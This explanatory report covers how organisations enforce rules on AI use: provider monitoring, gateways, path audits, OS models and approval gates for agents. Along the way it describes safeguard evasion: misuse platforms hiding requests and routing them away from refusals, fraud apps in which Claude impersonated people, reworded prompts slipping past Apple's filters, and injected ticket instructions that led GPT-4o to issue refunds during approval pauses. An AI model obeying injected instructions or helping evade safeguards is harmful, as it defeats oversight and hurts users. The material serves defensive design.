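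According to Anthropic, the virus researchers' platform took advantage of this by sending users' requests through a service with zero data retention to hide their content, and those users could still reach Claude this way after the bans. The platform's developers had to use other accounts for their own work, and what they wrote there helped investigators understand the operation. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biology requires identity checks and some data retention.

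One argument against storing conversations is that it exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Ansari points to research showing that checking individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than overseeing the training of a model. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but a person or program had to examine them to find that out.

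The Moonshot case shows how far this can reach. One user uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to check whether a particular person was behaving abnormally, presumably thinking that only Kimi would process it. Anthropic's investigators received the footage and published a description of it. In a more sympathetic case, an engineer exposed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies the same way, with no means of knowing that an American company would receive them. Both users had chosen a different provider and had never agreed to Anthropic's terms.

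### Summaries instead of transcripts

Providers can learn about usage without employees reading conversations. Anthropic described a system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these to group the summaries into clusters. A model then writes a title for each cluster, and the system discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts. An employee might see only that 2,000 people had asked for help with nursing applications.

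Clio can find coordinated abuse. It found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of their conversations broke a rule on its own. But to protect individuals' privacy, a system like this drops clusters that come from too few accounts, so it can miss one person misusing the model. It would drop the analyst's 300 surname questions because they all come from one account. And to suspend anyone in a suspicious cluster, the provider has to link the summaries back to accounts, which removes much of the privacy the summaries offered.

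### Work divided among providers

A provider has only its own records, however long it keeps them. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies spread their distillation across providers and platforms so that no single one can detect it. They also say that the companies' software automatically switches routes when a provider blocks one. Some requests also pass through aggregators, which are services that combine access to many models and remove information about the user.

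Some operators give each model the jobs its safeguards allow. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, first tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then had another American company's best model solve hacking exercises, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic would see a customer grading exercises in its logs, and the other company would see a customer solving them.

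The virus researchers' platform did the same more systematically. Its developers routed biology requests to more permissive models and wrote an automatic test that failed if Claude received a request it would refuse. Anthropic therefore stopped receiving the most worrying requests, which could look like success in its own statistics.

Fraud can be just as hard to detect from a single exchange or a single provider's records. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. A second company's model suggested replies to the studio's human workers, and a third company's model generated pictures. Sharing indicators can help providers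 piece together such a scheme, but only after one of them has recognised that something is wrong.

Providers also can't see what happens to an answer after they send it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime paid data vendors for transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The original users may have been honest customers of a third-party application that quietly saved their conversations. In that case, Anthropic would find no suspicious requests, because the misuse began when the transcripts were sold.

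### What the logs would show about the lender

A breach of rule A also begins after the provider sends the answer, so longer logs don't help much, with one partial exception. If the lender also uses the model to write its refusal letters, the provider could measure the time between each recommendation and the request for the letter. A gap of three seconds in all of 5,000 cases would show that no loan officer had reviewed the recommendations before the system requested the letters. But a lender that drafts letters immediately and holds them for review would leave the same record as one that posts them unread, so the timing would give a regulator a reason to ask questions but wouldn't prove a breach.

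Monitoring suits rule B better, because it could reveal the surname questions and also the hidden breach that no text filter could find, in which the model quietly uses a surname as a proxy for ethnicity. One refusal can't show this, but thousands might. Suppose the model recommends refusing 20% of 8,000 applicants with one group of surnames and 26% of 2,000 applicants with another. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

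√(0.20 × 0.80 / 8,000 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 2,000) ≈ 0.011

The gap of 0.06 is more than five times as large, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Differences in income might, so whoever investigates would have to compare applicants with similar finances. They would also have to sort the surnames by likely ethnicity, which rule B forbids unless the lender makes the exception for bias checks discussed earlier.

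A provider probably wouldn't do any of this. It looks for campaigns that threaten its business or public safety, and a lender's interest in surnames threatens neither. Lenders also tend to ask for zero data retention, which would leave the provider with no text to analyse. The lender's own gateway handles the same requests and answers, so the lender can record them and keep the records for as long as privacy law allows.

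## What can an organisation enforce on its own network and devices?

The lender's gateway can record only the requests that pass through it, and an analyst who opens a chatbot in her browser bypasses it. To make the gateway compulsory, the lender has to move all its provider keys there, so that no application or employee holds one, and set its network to block all connections to model providers except those from the gateway.

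Moving the keys achieves little by itself. A developer who no longer has the lender's key can open an account with his own credit card, and the provider will treat him as a new customer. Without the network block, the gateway remains a cooperative control, because it checks only what people choose to send through it.

The block is easier to apply to servers than to staff laptops. The server that runs the loan system needs to reach only a handful of addresses, so a firewall can refuse all others. Staff laptops need most of the web, so the firewall has to block sites from a list, and an AI service that isn't on the list gets through. The list also has to include intermediaries such as OpenRouter, which offer the same models at a different address. Because requests are encrypted, the firewall can usually read only the name of the site. To read the text as well, the lender would have to install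 its own certificate on every laptop and decrypt the traffic.

### One request through the gateway

Suppose the analyst types "Where does the surname Okafor come from?" into the lender's office assistant. The gateway first checks who is asking. Raghav and colleagues advise against relying only on identity claims from the software being controlled, since the assistant could then name any employee as the user. The lender's sign-in system should separately confirm the analyst's identity to the gateway.

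The gateway then compares the request with its rules. In Raghav and colleagues' design, a rule can allow a request, deny it or hold it until a person approves. If several rules apply, denying takes priority over holding, and holding over allowing. If no rule applies, the gateway refuses the request. The analyst's request passes because she may use the assistant for general questions, and a rule about who may use which model doesn't depend on what the question means.

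The gateway can also redact personal details. It might replace "Okafor" with "NAME_17" and put the name back when the answer returns. A letter to Mrs Okafor would come out normally, but the analyst's question would become "Where does the surname NAME_17 come from?", which no model can answer. For rule B, redaction has an advantage over a classifier because the gateway doesn't have to guess why the analyst is asking. If the gateway removed names and postcodes from loan applications, the model couldn't use them as proxies for ethnicity.

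Redaction has gaps too. The analyst could type the surname with spaces between the characters, and a supporting letter might mention the applicant's birthplace or first language. The compliance team would also need a key that turns redaction off for its bias checks.

Finally, the gateway attaches the provider's key, forwards the request and logs it. The log might contain only the user, model, time and cost, or it might include the text.

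The gateway can do less for rule A. It could hold back any answer that recommends refusal until a loan officer has read it, but the loan system could still record a refusal without waiting for the answer. (The next section discusses gates at the ledger and on an agent's tools.)

In tests of Raghav and colleagues' prototype, checking a request against 1,000 rules took a median of about 3 milliseconds. Redacting personal details with Presidio, an open-source tool, took 2.4 seconds on average. At that speed, redaction would add two minutes a day for a loan officer who sends 50 requests, and 40 minutes for an agent that makes 1,000 calls one after another. The redaction figure is rough, because redaction combined with a scan for passwords and other secrets took only 1.9 seconds. Something else, such as start-up time, probably affected the results. The test measured delay but not how many names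 the tool missed.

### The gateway at Fontys ICT

Huijts and Suilen (2025), in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*, describe a gateway they ran for six months with 300 users at Fontys ICT, a Dutch university of applied sciences. Before the pilot, students and staff used whichever AI tools they liked. Some staff paid for subscriptions with personal cards and claimed the money back, and students connected their coursework to providers with generous free tiers. Fontys decided that buying subscriptions for everyone would cost too much and that running all the models itself would take too much hardware and staff time.

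Users signed in to a chat site with their university account and chose from the models available to their group. A commercial gateway, Portkey, forwarded their requests, by default to data centres in the European Union. Claude models ran only in the United States, so users needed approval for them and had to tick a separate box for each risk. Fontys handled its most sensitive work on its own hardware.

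Fontys issued keys to projects that needed to call models from their own software. The keys worked only at the gateway, and each had its own permissions and spending limit. Applicants had to describe the project, estimate their usage and show that they had first tried a model on their own machine. Students also needed a supervisor's support. The technical team usually approved suitable requests within two working days.

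Each approved user got $10 and could get another $10 once, for a good reason. Few ran out. The chat site never reached its cap of $500 a month for the whole institution, which works out to at most $1.67 a month for each of its 300 users. These amounts cover only model use, not the time of the people who built the system and reviewed requests, so they understate what a lender would pay.

Huijts and Suilen say that, because the gateway checks group membership, "even technically savvy users cannot bypass the restriction". That is true for the university's own accounts, but a student could still buy a Claude subscription and use it from home. Fontys does not describe blocking other routes, and Huijts and Suilen think banning commercial tools in education is neither realistic nor desirable. By the standard set out above, the gateway was a cooperative control that attracted users by being free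 and convenient. This may be enough for a university that mainly wants fair access and predictable costs.

It would not be enough for rule B. Fontys logged each user's activity and spending without the text of requests, so a lender with the same setup would see that an analyst had sent 300 short requests but not that each contained a surname. A $10 limit probably wouldn't stop her either, since 300 short questions cost very little. Huijts and Suilen report no privacy incidents, but they had little way of knowing what people pasted into tools outside the gateway.

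The pilot's main difficulty was deciding what the gateway should enforce. The technical team added and removed models without written criteria, and its members prioritised different things. Huijts and Suilen conclude that an institution needs a designated AI officer or team with the authority to decide. At the lender, someone would have to decide whether the marketing department may send customers' names to a model, because the gateway applies whichever rule an administrator enters.

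### Systems that nobody has used at work

Fontys tested its gateway with people doing real work, but other designs have much less evidence behind them. Raghav and colleagues, for example, built a working rule engine and ran it on 1,400 prepared scenarios from fields such as banking and healthcare. It made the expected decision in 94.1% of them and got about 83 wrong. Prepared scenarios also can't show whether staff would try to get around the system.

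*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system that exists only as a design. It would scan network traffic, browser extensions and connections between online services to find unreported AI tools. A gateway would then check every interaction for sensitive data, false statements and unusual behaviour, and would allow, change or block it, usually in under 100 milliseconds. That target looks optimistic, because one of these tasks alone took 24 times as long in Raghav and colleagues' redaction test.

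Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe one version that sits in the path of AI traffic, which requires changes to the organisation's network. They also describe a monitoring version that runs alongside existing systems. It is easier to introduce, but it would record the analyst's question without blocking it.

### How common is unapproved use?

Security specialists call the use of AI tools without an employer's approval "shadow AI". Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2026 study of data breaches by IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which covered 602 organisations in 16 countries. Among organisations that had suffered a breach, the share reporting incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. The share requiring the IT department to approve AI tools before deployment fell from 45% to 38%.

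These figures suggest that unapproved use is a growing problem, but they don't show how common it is among employers. The breach figures cover only organisations that have had a breach, so careless organisations may be overrepresented. IBM also sells security products.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi also report that 66% of employees at large organisations have used unauthorised AI tools. They don't give the sample size or the question asked, and "unauthorised" use could range from pasting in a customer's bank statement to asking for a synonym. They also report a nearby statistic inconsistently, saying in one place that 47.1% of companies' AI agents are actively monitored and in another that 47.1% are not. The 66% figure may be right, but it is too poorly supported for a lender to base its plans on.

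Even without a reliable percentage, the Fontys case shows how unapproved use can arise from ordinary motives. Fontys had licensed only Microsoft's Copilot, which users considered weaker than the AI tools they already knew.

### Listing every path

A lender can look for gaps in complete mediation with what Raghav and colleagues call an unmediated-path audit. The lender lists every path by which the software under control can affect anything outside that software's boundary, and marks each one as mediated, explicitly blocked or an accepted risk. Gaps matter because a rule engine can't refuse a request that never reaches it, even if it refuses everything by default.

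The table below applies the audit to rule B, listing the ways an applicant's details could reach a model. It uses the label "open" rather than "accepted risk", which implies that someone knew about a path and chose to leave it. A lender will probably find paths that nobody has made a decision about.

| Path | What the lender can do | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Loan system to provider, through the gateway | Check, redact and log each request | Mediated |
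| Loan system directly to provider | Let the server connect only to approved addresses | Blocked |
| Chatbot website on a work laptop | Block the AI sites it knows about | Blocked for known sites, open for others |
| AI feature inside a purchased product | Switch it off, if the vendor allows this | Blocked if off, otherwise open |
| Chatbot on a personal phone | Limit who can see or copy applicants' details | Open |
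| Model built into a laptop's operating system | Switch off applications' access to it | Blocked |
| Model that someone has copied onto a laptop | Allow only approved software to run | Blocked if the restriction works, otherwise open |

AI use is easiest to overlook when it happens inside a purchased product. Suppose the lender stores loan applications in a document system, and an update adds a button that summarises each file. When a loan officer clicks it, the vendor's server sends the file to a model. That transfer doesn't pass through the lender's gateway, and the only traffic at the lender's firewall is the same encrypted connection to the vendor as the day before. If the product has no setting to turn the button off, the lender has to rely on the vendor's promises or stop using the product.

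Fontys faced a version of this problem because Copilot came with its existing Microsoft Office licences. In December 2024 SURF, the Dutch education and research network, advised institutions against using Copilot, partly because it was unclear what data the product collected. SURF lowered Copilot's risk rating to medium in September 2025. A lender that had marked Copilot as blocked in December 2024 would have had reason to reconsider after the new rating, so the audit needs repeating.

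Network rules can't stop the analyst from photographing a list of surnames on her screen with her phone and sending it to a chatbot over a mobile connection. The lender can make this harder by limiting the data she sees. If the loan system shows her application numbers instead of names, she has no list of surnames to photograph. This protects applicants whichever model she uses, although staff who write to applicants still need their names.

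A model on a laptop needs no network connection, so neither the gateway nor the firewall will detect its use. The lender can prevent staff from installing software on work laptops, but it can't do the same with an analyst's computer at home. (A later section deals with models that anyone can download.)

Listing the paths can be harder than closing them. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a US Government Accountability Office review that found only 5 of 20 federal agencies had comprehensive information on each of their AI uses. These were officially adopted uses, which ought to be easier to find than a subscription on an employee's personal card. The lender could look for such subscriptions in expense claims and compare its provider's monthly bill with the gateway's log. If the bill shows 10,000 more requests than the log, someone is bypassing the gateway with a key that should not exist.

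For rule A, the lender would need a different list, one of every program and person that can record a refusal in the ledger or send a letter.

### Models built into the operating system

Windows and Apple's operating systems now include language models that applications can use, such as Microsoft's small model Phi Silica, so the operating system is a possible enforcement point. According to Microsoft's setup guide, an application must declare a capability named systemAIModels to use Windows' built-in models. It does this in its manifest, a file that describes the application to Windows. Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* adds that the application needs a "package identity", which lets Windows recognise it while it runs. An application that lacks either the capability or the identity may get an access error. For Phi Silica, developers may also have to request an unlock token from Microsoft.

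The application can't skip these checks, because Windows controls the model. But the manifest line only requests access to the models, and any developer can add it. A permitted application can send the model questions about loan terms or about surnames.

Users and administrators can also withdraw permission. In *Phi Silica in the Windows App SDK*, an early version of its documentation, Microsoft promised controls to turn the model off for a whole device, a user or one application. A settings page now shows which third-party applications have used Windows' generative models in the past seven days and lets the user choose which may use them, according to the forum tutorial *See Text and Image Generation Recent Activity by Apps in Windows 11*. An administrator can set this for everyone who uses a computer, as *Enable or Disable Apps Access to Generative AI in Windows 11* explains. The lender's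 IT department could use this to stop every application on a work laptop from using the built-in model.

When hardware or policy makes the built-in model unavailable, Microsoft advises developers to hide the feature that uses it or switch to an alternative, such as a cloud AI service. A lender that turned off the model to protect applicants' data might therefore cause an application to send the same data to a company on the internet. The network block would have to stop that request. The Windows setting also doesn't affect cloud services that someone opens in a browser, as Richard notes in *How to Enable or Disable Text and Image Generation for Apps*.

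Microsoft also gives an application's developer some control over how strict the content filter is. The filter runs outside the application, but in Microsoft's sample code for Phi Silica, the calling application sets how severe the violent content in a prompt may be before the filter blocks it.

Apple puts more emphasis on checking content. Its Foundation Models framework gives applications access to the model behind Apple Intelligence. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists the model as available from version 26 of its operating systems. According to WWDC Notes, a site that summarises Apple's developer sessions, the framework automatically screens instructions, prompts and tool calls for harmful content, then filters the model's answers. If a check fails, the application receives an error.

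Create with Swift's tutorial *Exploring the Foundation Models framework* says that developers can't turn off this default protection "at present". Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference* describes Apple's guardrails as settings that control how the model blocks or flags harmful content, so developers may have some choice over how the guardrails work.

Some developers complain that the checks block harmless or helpful uses. *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes an application that asks people why they want to open social media and displays crisis support if they seem to be in distress. Its developer reports that the checks often block the model's response in such conversations, so the application can't tell that the person needs help. In another thread, *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer reports frequent errors when analysing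 innocent songs on iOS 27, with different results for identical requests. Another developer got past the problem by asking for a summary of "the text" instead of the content. These are individual complaints, but they suggest that the operating system's checks make the same kinds of mistake as a provider's filters, and that a small change of wording can affect the result.

Apple's checks look for content that Apple considers harmful, which may not include the inferences about ethnicity that an employer bans. *Apple Foundation Models*, a developer's guide, reports that test versions of iOS 27 let applications use a larger model on Apple's servers through the same framework. Text sent to that model leaves the phone, so the lender's audit would need a separate line for it.

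An application that includes its own model avoids both companies' checks. Microsoft supports this with one tool for running open models on a device and another that lets developers supply their own. The lender's setting for the built-in model would have no effect on such an application, and only a rule about which applications may run on the laptop would help.

### What monitoring costs staff

A gateway that logs text also collects things that staff never meant to share with their employer. A loan officer might ask the office assistant to reword an email about her sick leave, and the gateway would log that request alongside questions about loans. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi point out that, according to the European Data Protection Board, even harmless-looking prompts often contain personal data, so European privacy law applies to them. The discovery system they propose would also record which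 employee used which unapproved tool and how often.

Leaving out the text, as Fontys did, reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it. Fontys's dashboards broke activity down by user, so an administrator could still see how much each person used AI.

The lender could log its two kinds of traffic differently. It may need to keep the text of requests from the loan system, which concern applicants, so that it can investigate complaints. For requests that staff make through the office assistant, it could log only the time, user and model. But the log would then not show that an analyst had asked about surnames. As a compromise, the lender could run a classifier at the gateway and keep a request's text only when the classifier flags it, though false alarms would expose some innocent requests.

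Closing the paths outside the gateway would intrude even more. If the lender decrypted all web traffic on work laptops, it could read an employee's messages to her doctor. Management software on personal phones would extend the intrusion to employees' time outside work. For rule B, hiding surnames from staff who don't need them seems a better first step, because it protects applicants without monitoring anyone.

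### One point of failure

A compulsory gateway is also an attractive target, because it holds all the organisation's provider keys and a single breach could expose them all. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi describe an attack in March 2026 on LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to AI models, which they say was present in about 36% of cloud environments. The attackers inserted malicious code into two versions of the software and collected credentials from thousands of organisations before anyone noticed.

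Spending limits reduce the damage from a stolen key. Fontys capped spending on its chat site's key and on the keys it issued to projects, so a thief with a project key could have spent only what was left of that key's small budget. If the provider accepted the lender's keys only from the gateway's network address, they would not work elsewhere, although an attacker who controlled the gateway could still use them. Raghav and colleagues recommend that the software being controlled should have no access to the rules or the logs, and that nobody should be able to change log entries without detection.

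The gateway can also stop working. Each added check makes this more likely. For example, if a mandatory redaction tool crashes, it can hold up every request. When a step is critical to security, Raghav and colleagues recommend failing closed by default, which means blocking requests if the step fails, and recording any exception openly. Because the network block leaves the loan system no other way to reach a model, loan applications then wait until someone repairs the gateway.

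The lender could run a second gateway with the same rules, which costs more but keeps the control in place. A cheaper option is an emergency firewall rule that lets the loan system contact the provider directly. The audit should list that rule as an open path, because someone may switch it on during an outage and forget to switch it off.

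## Can a gate outside the application stop an AI's decisions from taking effect?

The lender can enforce rule A without blocking every way to reach a model. Suppose a loan officer asks a chatbot on his own phone whether to refuse Mrs Okafor a loan, and it recommends refusal. His question has bypassed the gateway, but the refusal takes effect only when someone records it, and all refusals go into one ledger that the lender runs.

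A check at the ledger controls the effect of a decision instead of the call to the model. Similarly, a payment system can reject any transfer over €10,000 that lacks a second person's approval, and a database can reject an unapproved command to delete customer records. These checks work the same way whichever model or application proposed the action, and even if no model was involved, so the lender can change providers without changing its check.

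### What the ledger would have to check

The approval that the ledger requires for each refusal can be a loan officer's digital signature. Software produces the signature from the text and the officer's secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that her key signed exactly that text. The loan system has no copy of the secret key, so it can't sign its own proposals.

Each proposed refusal goes to a separate review system, which fetches the applicant's documents directly from the lender's files. The review system is separate because a loan system that built the officer's screen could show her one case and collect her signature for another. The officer reads the documents and signs a short statement with the application number, the decision, the version of the file she read and a single-use serial number. The ledger checks the statement and records the refusal. The mailing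 system prints refusal letters only for refusals in the ledger.

| What the loan system might do | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Record a refusal without approval | There is no valid signature |
| Attach one applicant's approval to another's refusal | The application numbers differ |
| Use Monday's approval after new payslips arrive on Tuesday | The file version has changed |
| Use an old approval a second time | The ledger has already accepted that serial number |
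| Write to the ledger's database directly | The database accepts only the ledger's own credentials |
| Send a letter without recording a refusal | The mailing system finds no matching entry |

*Sovereign Execution Broker* describes a broker that makes similar checks and is the only component that can obtain credentials to change cloud infrastructure. A separate approval service signs a certificate that states the operation, its target and its settings. The broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that the certificate is still valid and unused, and that the infrastructure hasn't changed since the approval. For example, if an agent gets approval to open a network port and an administrator then shuts down that part of the network, the broker refuses the request. If every check passes, the broker creates a temporary credential limited to the approved task.

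In a prototype, these steps added a median of 28 milliseconds to a change in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and 137 milliseconds to a firewall change on Amazon's cloud. Most of the Amazon delay came from looking up the firewall's current state. A ledger that looks up the current version of a loan file would add a similar kind of delay, which hardly matters next to the minutes an officer spends reading.

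The broker's designers, who work for OpenKedge.io and are developing the system around it, also ran nine kinds of attack and fault 1,000 times each, and the broker blocked every unauthorised change. This is good evidence that the checks work as intended, but weak evidence that they would stop attacks the designers didn't think of. The temporary credentials are also a small weakness. Amazon's last at least 15 minutes, so a thief could use a stolen one for that long, though only within its narrow limits.

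Approvals can also become outdated while an action waits. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate a queued message. The lender's mailing system should therefore check the ledger again just before printing, in case an officer has reversed the refusal since the letter was queued.

### Why this doesn't work for rule B

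A gate on the ledger wouldn't enforce rule B, because the ledger never receives the question put to the model. Gates on other systems wouldn't help either, because the rule is broken as soon as the model's estimate of an applicant's ethnicity appears on the analyst's screen.

If the estimate does influence a decision, the gate still can't detect that. Suppose one officer refuses an applicant because his income is too low, and another refuses a similar applicant after asking a model about her surname. Both officers sign the same kind of statement, and the ledger correctly accepts both. To block the question itself, the lender has to control the request to the model, which again requires the gateway.

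### What pause, reject, cancel and timeout are taken to promise

Agent frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents, include controls that pause a run until a person approves an action, reject the action, cancel the run or stop it after a time limit. A lender that builds an agent might think these controls already give it a gate for rule A. In *Stop Means Stop*, independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested whether they work as people expect.

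He wrote down four things that someone using the controls would reasonably assume. No action that needs approval takes place while a run is paused for approval. A rejected action never takes place. No action happens twice when a run resumes. A run takes no further action after the user learns that it has been cancelled or has timed out. The frameworks don't formally guarantee any of this, but their documentation encourages users to assume it. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, says that its control can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input".

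Khan then wrote small test programs for six widely used frameworks. The programs used no AI model, because the controls belong to the framework and should work whatever the model does. Each program recorded when an action took place relative to the pause, rejection, cancellation or timeout.

| Framework | Another branch acts during an approval pause | Action repeats after approval | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after timeout |
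|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No prior approval to test | Not tested | Yes | Yes, before the user is told |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most serious fault arises because frameworks run branches of a task in parallel. Suppose an agent decides to record a refusal in the ledger and email the applicant in the same step. The framework pauses the first branch to ask an officer to approve the ledger entry, but the other branch keeps running and sends the email. By the time the officer rejects the refusal, the applicant has already read that she was refused. All five frameworks that ask for approval before an action had this fault. CrewAI asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has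 no pause of this kind.

Repeated actions have a different cause. LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the start. If the step charges a fee and then asks for approval, the customer pays twice. LangGraph's documentation warns about this. Three other frameworks avoid repeating actions by saving completed work.

Cancellation often fails when a tool runs on its own thread, a separate line of execution that the framework can't interrupt. The user sees the run stop, but the tool finishes its work. The OpenAI framework avoids the same problem with timeouts by not allowing a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so at least some of these faults can be prevented.

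Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph to measure when the parallel fault occurs. All 577 actions that were on another branch but in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the approval on its own branch. Developers can therefore avoid the fault in LangGraph by putting every consequential action after the approval, on the same branch. This is harder when the model decides during the run which tools to call together.

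### How often models trigger the fault

Khan tested whether real models would trigger the fault by running four models on three tasks in LangGraph, 100 times per task for each model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a consequential action happened while the run was waiting for approval. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while DeepSeek's model had none. GPT-4o had similar results in two of the other frameworks.

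The total of 215 doesn't estimate how often this fault happens in ordinary use, because Khan chose the three tasks most likely to cause it. The fault occurred every time a model proposed the consequential action together with a harmless lookup, because Khan's test program put the approval request and the action on parallel branches. The runs therefore measure how often the models proposed such combinations.

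On ordinary tasks, models rarely combined an action that needed approval with a harmless lookup in the same turn. Khan examined 431 turns by GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations in which a model looks up and changes bookings or orders. In 71 of those turns, the model proposed at least one action that would have needed approval, but none of the 71 also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time, so the fault was not triggered. Khan also collected 13 public bug reports of related failures, but none described an action taking place while somebody was deciding whether to approve it.

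The fault could still affect the lender, because recording a refusal and notifying the applicant are two consequential actions. GPT-4o proposed two or more such actions together in 9 of its 52 relevant turns on τ-bench. When Khan wrote five jobs that each called for two, such as publishing software and announcing it, GPT-4o proposed both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also trigger the fault. Khan hid an instruction in a customer's support ticket to issue a refund, and GPT-4o obeyed it in 95 of 100 runs. In all 95, the refund went out during the pause meant to prevent it.

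### SoundGate

Khan's solution is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the agent framework. Before a tool acts, it sends SoundGate the identity of the run and a name for the action, such as "refuse application 4417", and says whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then works through a fixed list:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses the repeat.
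3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The framework's branches still run in parallel, but a branch that gets ahead of the approval now receives a hold and can't act. Harmless work such as reading a file continues as before. When Khan repeated the 1,200 runs with SoundGate, no action took place during a pause. Each decision also carries a code made with a secret key, so an agent without the key can't approve its own actions.

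Connecting a tool takes about 22 lines of Python, most of which a developer can reuse. Finding every tool that needs connecting is harder. If the lender's developers forget the one that sends text messages, those messages will go out without a check by SoundGate, so to that extent SoundGate is still a cooperative control.

Khan closes this gap for network traffic with a rule in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The rule lets the agent's tools connect only to SoundGate's address. If a developer forgets to route a tool through SoundGate, the tool fails with a visible error the first time someone uses it, instead of sending an unapproved message.

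He tested this kind of confinement by running all five Python frameworks in an environment where SoundGate was the only reachable address. The tests used scripted plans because a program confined this way can't reach an outside model provider. They also used harmless stand-ins for real actions. In real use, a confined tool couldn't reach a payment company even after SoundGate released the payment, so the lender would presumably need another trusted component to carry out approved actions.

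SoundGate adds little delay. Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations in which SoundGate had to release every change to a customer's order, and approval was immediate. It released all 20 changes the model made, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, while the conversations lasted 30 to 40 seconds. A version that saves its decisions to disk before answering, so that a crash can't erase them, takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds.

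### What Khan proved about it

Khan proved mathematically that in a simplified model of SoundGate, the decision rules never release an action before it is approved, after it is rejected, after the run is cancelled, or more than once. He also ran the same 12 million random operations through the model and the program itself, and the results never differed, though he didn't prove that the two always match. The checking uncovered two faults during development, one of which could have released the same action twice.

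The proof assumes that the operating system and the program's code libraries can be trusted. It also assumes that every action goes through SoundGate, which only the kernel rule or thorough developers can ensure.

Framework developers could fix the parallel fault themselves. Khan argues that they would have to either make consequential branches wait for one another, which would slow execution, or build a similar gate into the framework. He prefers an outside gate because a company may use several frameworks and can't control when each one gets fixed. The same gate worked with Temporal, a system for running long business processes. Without the gate, Temporal prevented repeated actions but let a parallel branch act while another waited for approval.

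### Kairos and actions that need more evidence

SoundGate requires someone to specify which actions need approval, and sometimes nobody knows in advance. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that follows an online guide to set up a project. One step is to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Many legitimate projects use hooks, but this one is designed to steal the user's private key. Blocking all hooks would break legitimate work, but allowing this one may let it steal the key.

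Kairos can therefore defer a decision. It runs the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and checks the files and network requests that leave that machine. Following a written policy, Kairos refuses some actions outright and releases those that are based on trusted sources. It holds the rest while the agent keeps working. The new hook exists only in a temporary copy of the project, where it runs and tries to send out the key. The policy blocks that request, and a separate language model or a person then reviews what happened and discards the hook.

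When Kairos holds a network request, it gives the agent a stand-in reply so that the agent can continue. This works when the agent only needs a confirmation, but not when it needs real information from the reply. Kairos has to decide whether to allow those requests before sending them.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Kairos reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without protection. When they refused every deferred action instead of having a model review it, attack success barely changed, but the agent completed only 43% of ordinary tasks. On this benchmark, the written policy therefore provided most of the security, while the model's reviews allowed the agent to complete more ordinary tasks.

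These results come from simulated tools, which AgentDojo runs inside a single program. Hempel and colleagues connected Kairos to these tools through an adapter that reported each tool's name and the details of each action. At the virtual machine's real boundary, Kairos would have only file paths, network addresses and the data being sent, so its decisions may be less accurate. The researchers did measure the delay at the real boundary, where Kairos added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request.

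Attackers can also fool the reviewing model. On another benchmark, where attackers rewrote their instructions over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. In those cases, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewing model treated the attacker's text in it as the user's wishes.

Kairos would do no more to enforce rule B than the ledger does. It logs traffic to the model's provider but blocks none of it, because an agent can't work without its model. A question about an applicant's ethnicity would still reach the provider.

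The right design for the lender depends on who runs the system where the action takes effect. The lender owns its ledger, so it can follow the broker's approach and make the ledger reject anything without a valid approval, including refusals that people type in by hand. An outside email company won't check the lender's signatures, so for emails the lender needs something like SoundGate or Kairos between the agent and the outside world, though neither would stop an employee from writing to the applicant directly.

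### Channels without a gate

An agent doesn't always need a network connection to affect the outside world. Suppose the lender's mailing system prints every letter in a shared folder at midnight. An agent that can write to the folder can send a refusal without connecting to anything, so a kernel rule about network traffic won't stop it. Khan tested a further restriction that also blocks file writes, shared memory and direct communication with other programs on the same machine. It blocked all three channels for a test tool that could otherwise get out through them. But the lender has to set up the restriction for each tool and make exceptions for the folders the tool legitimately needs.

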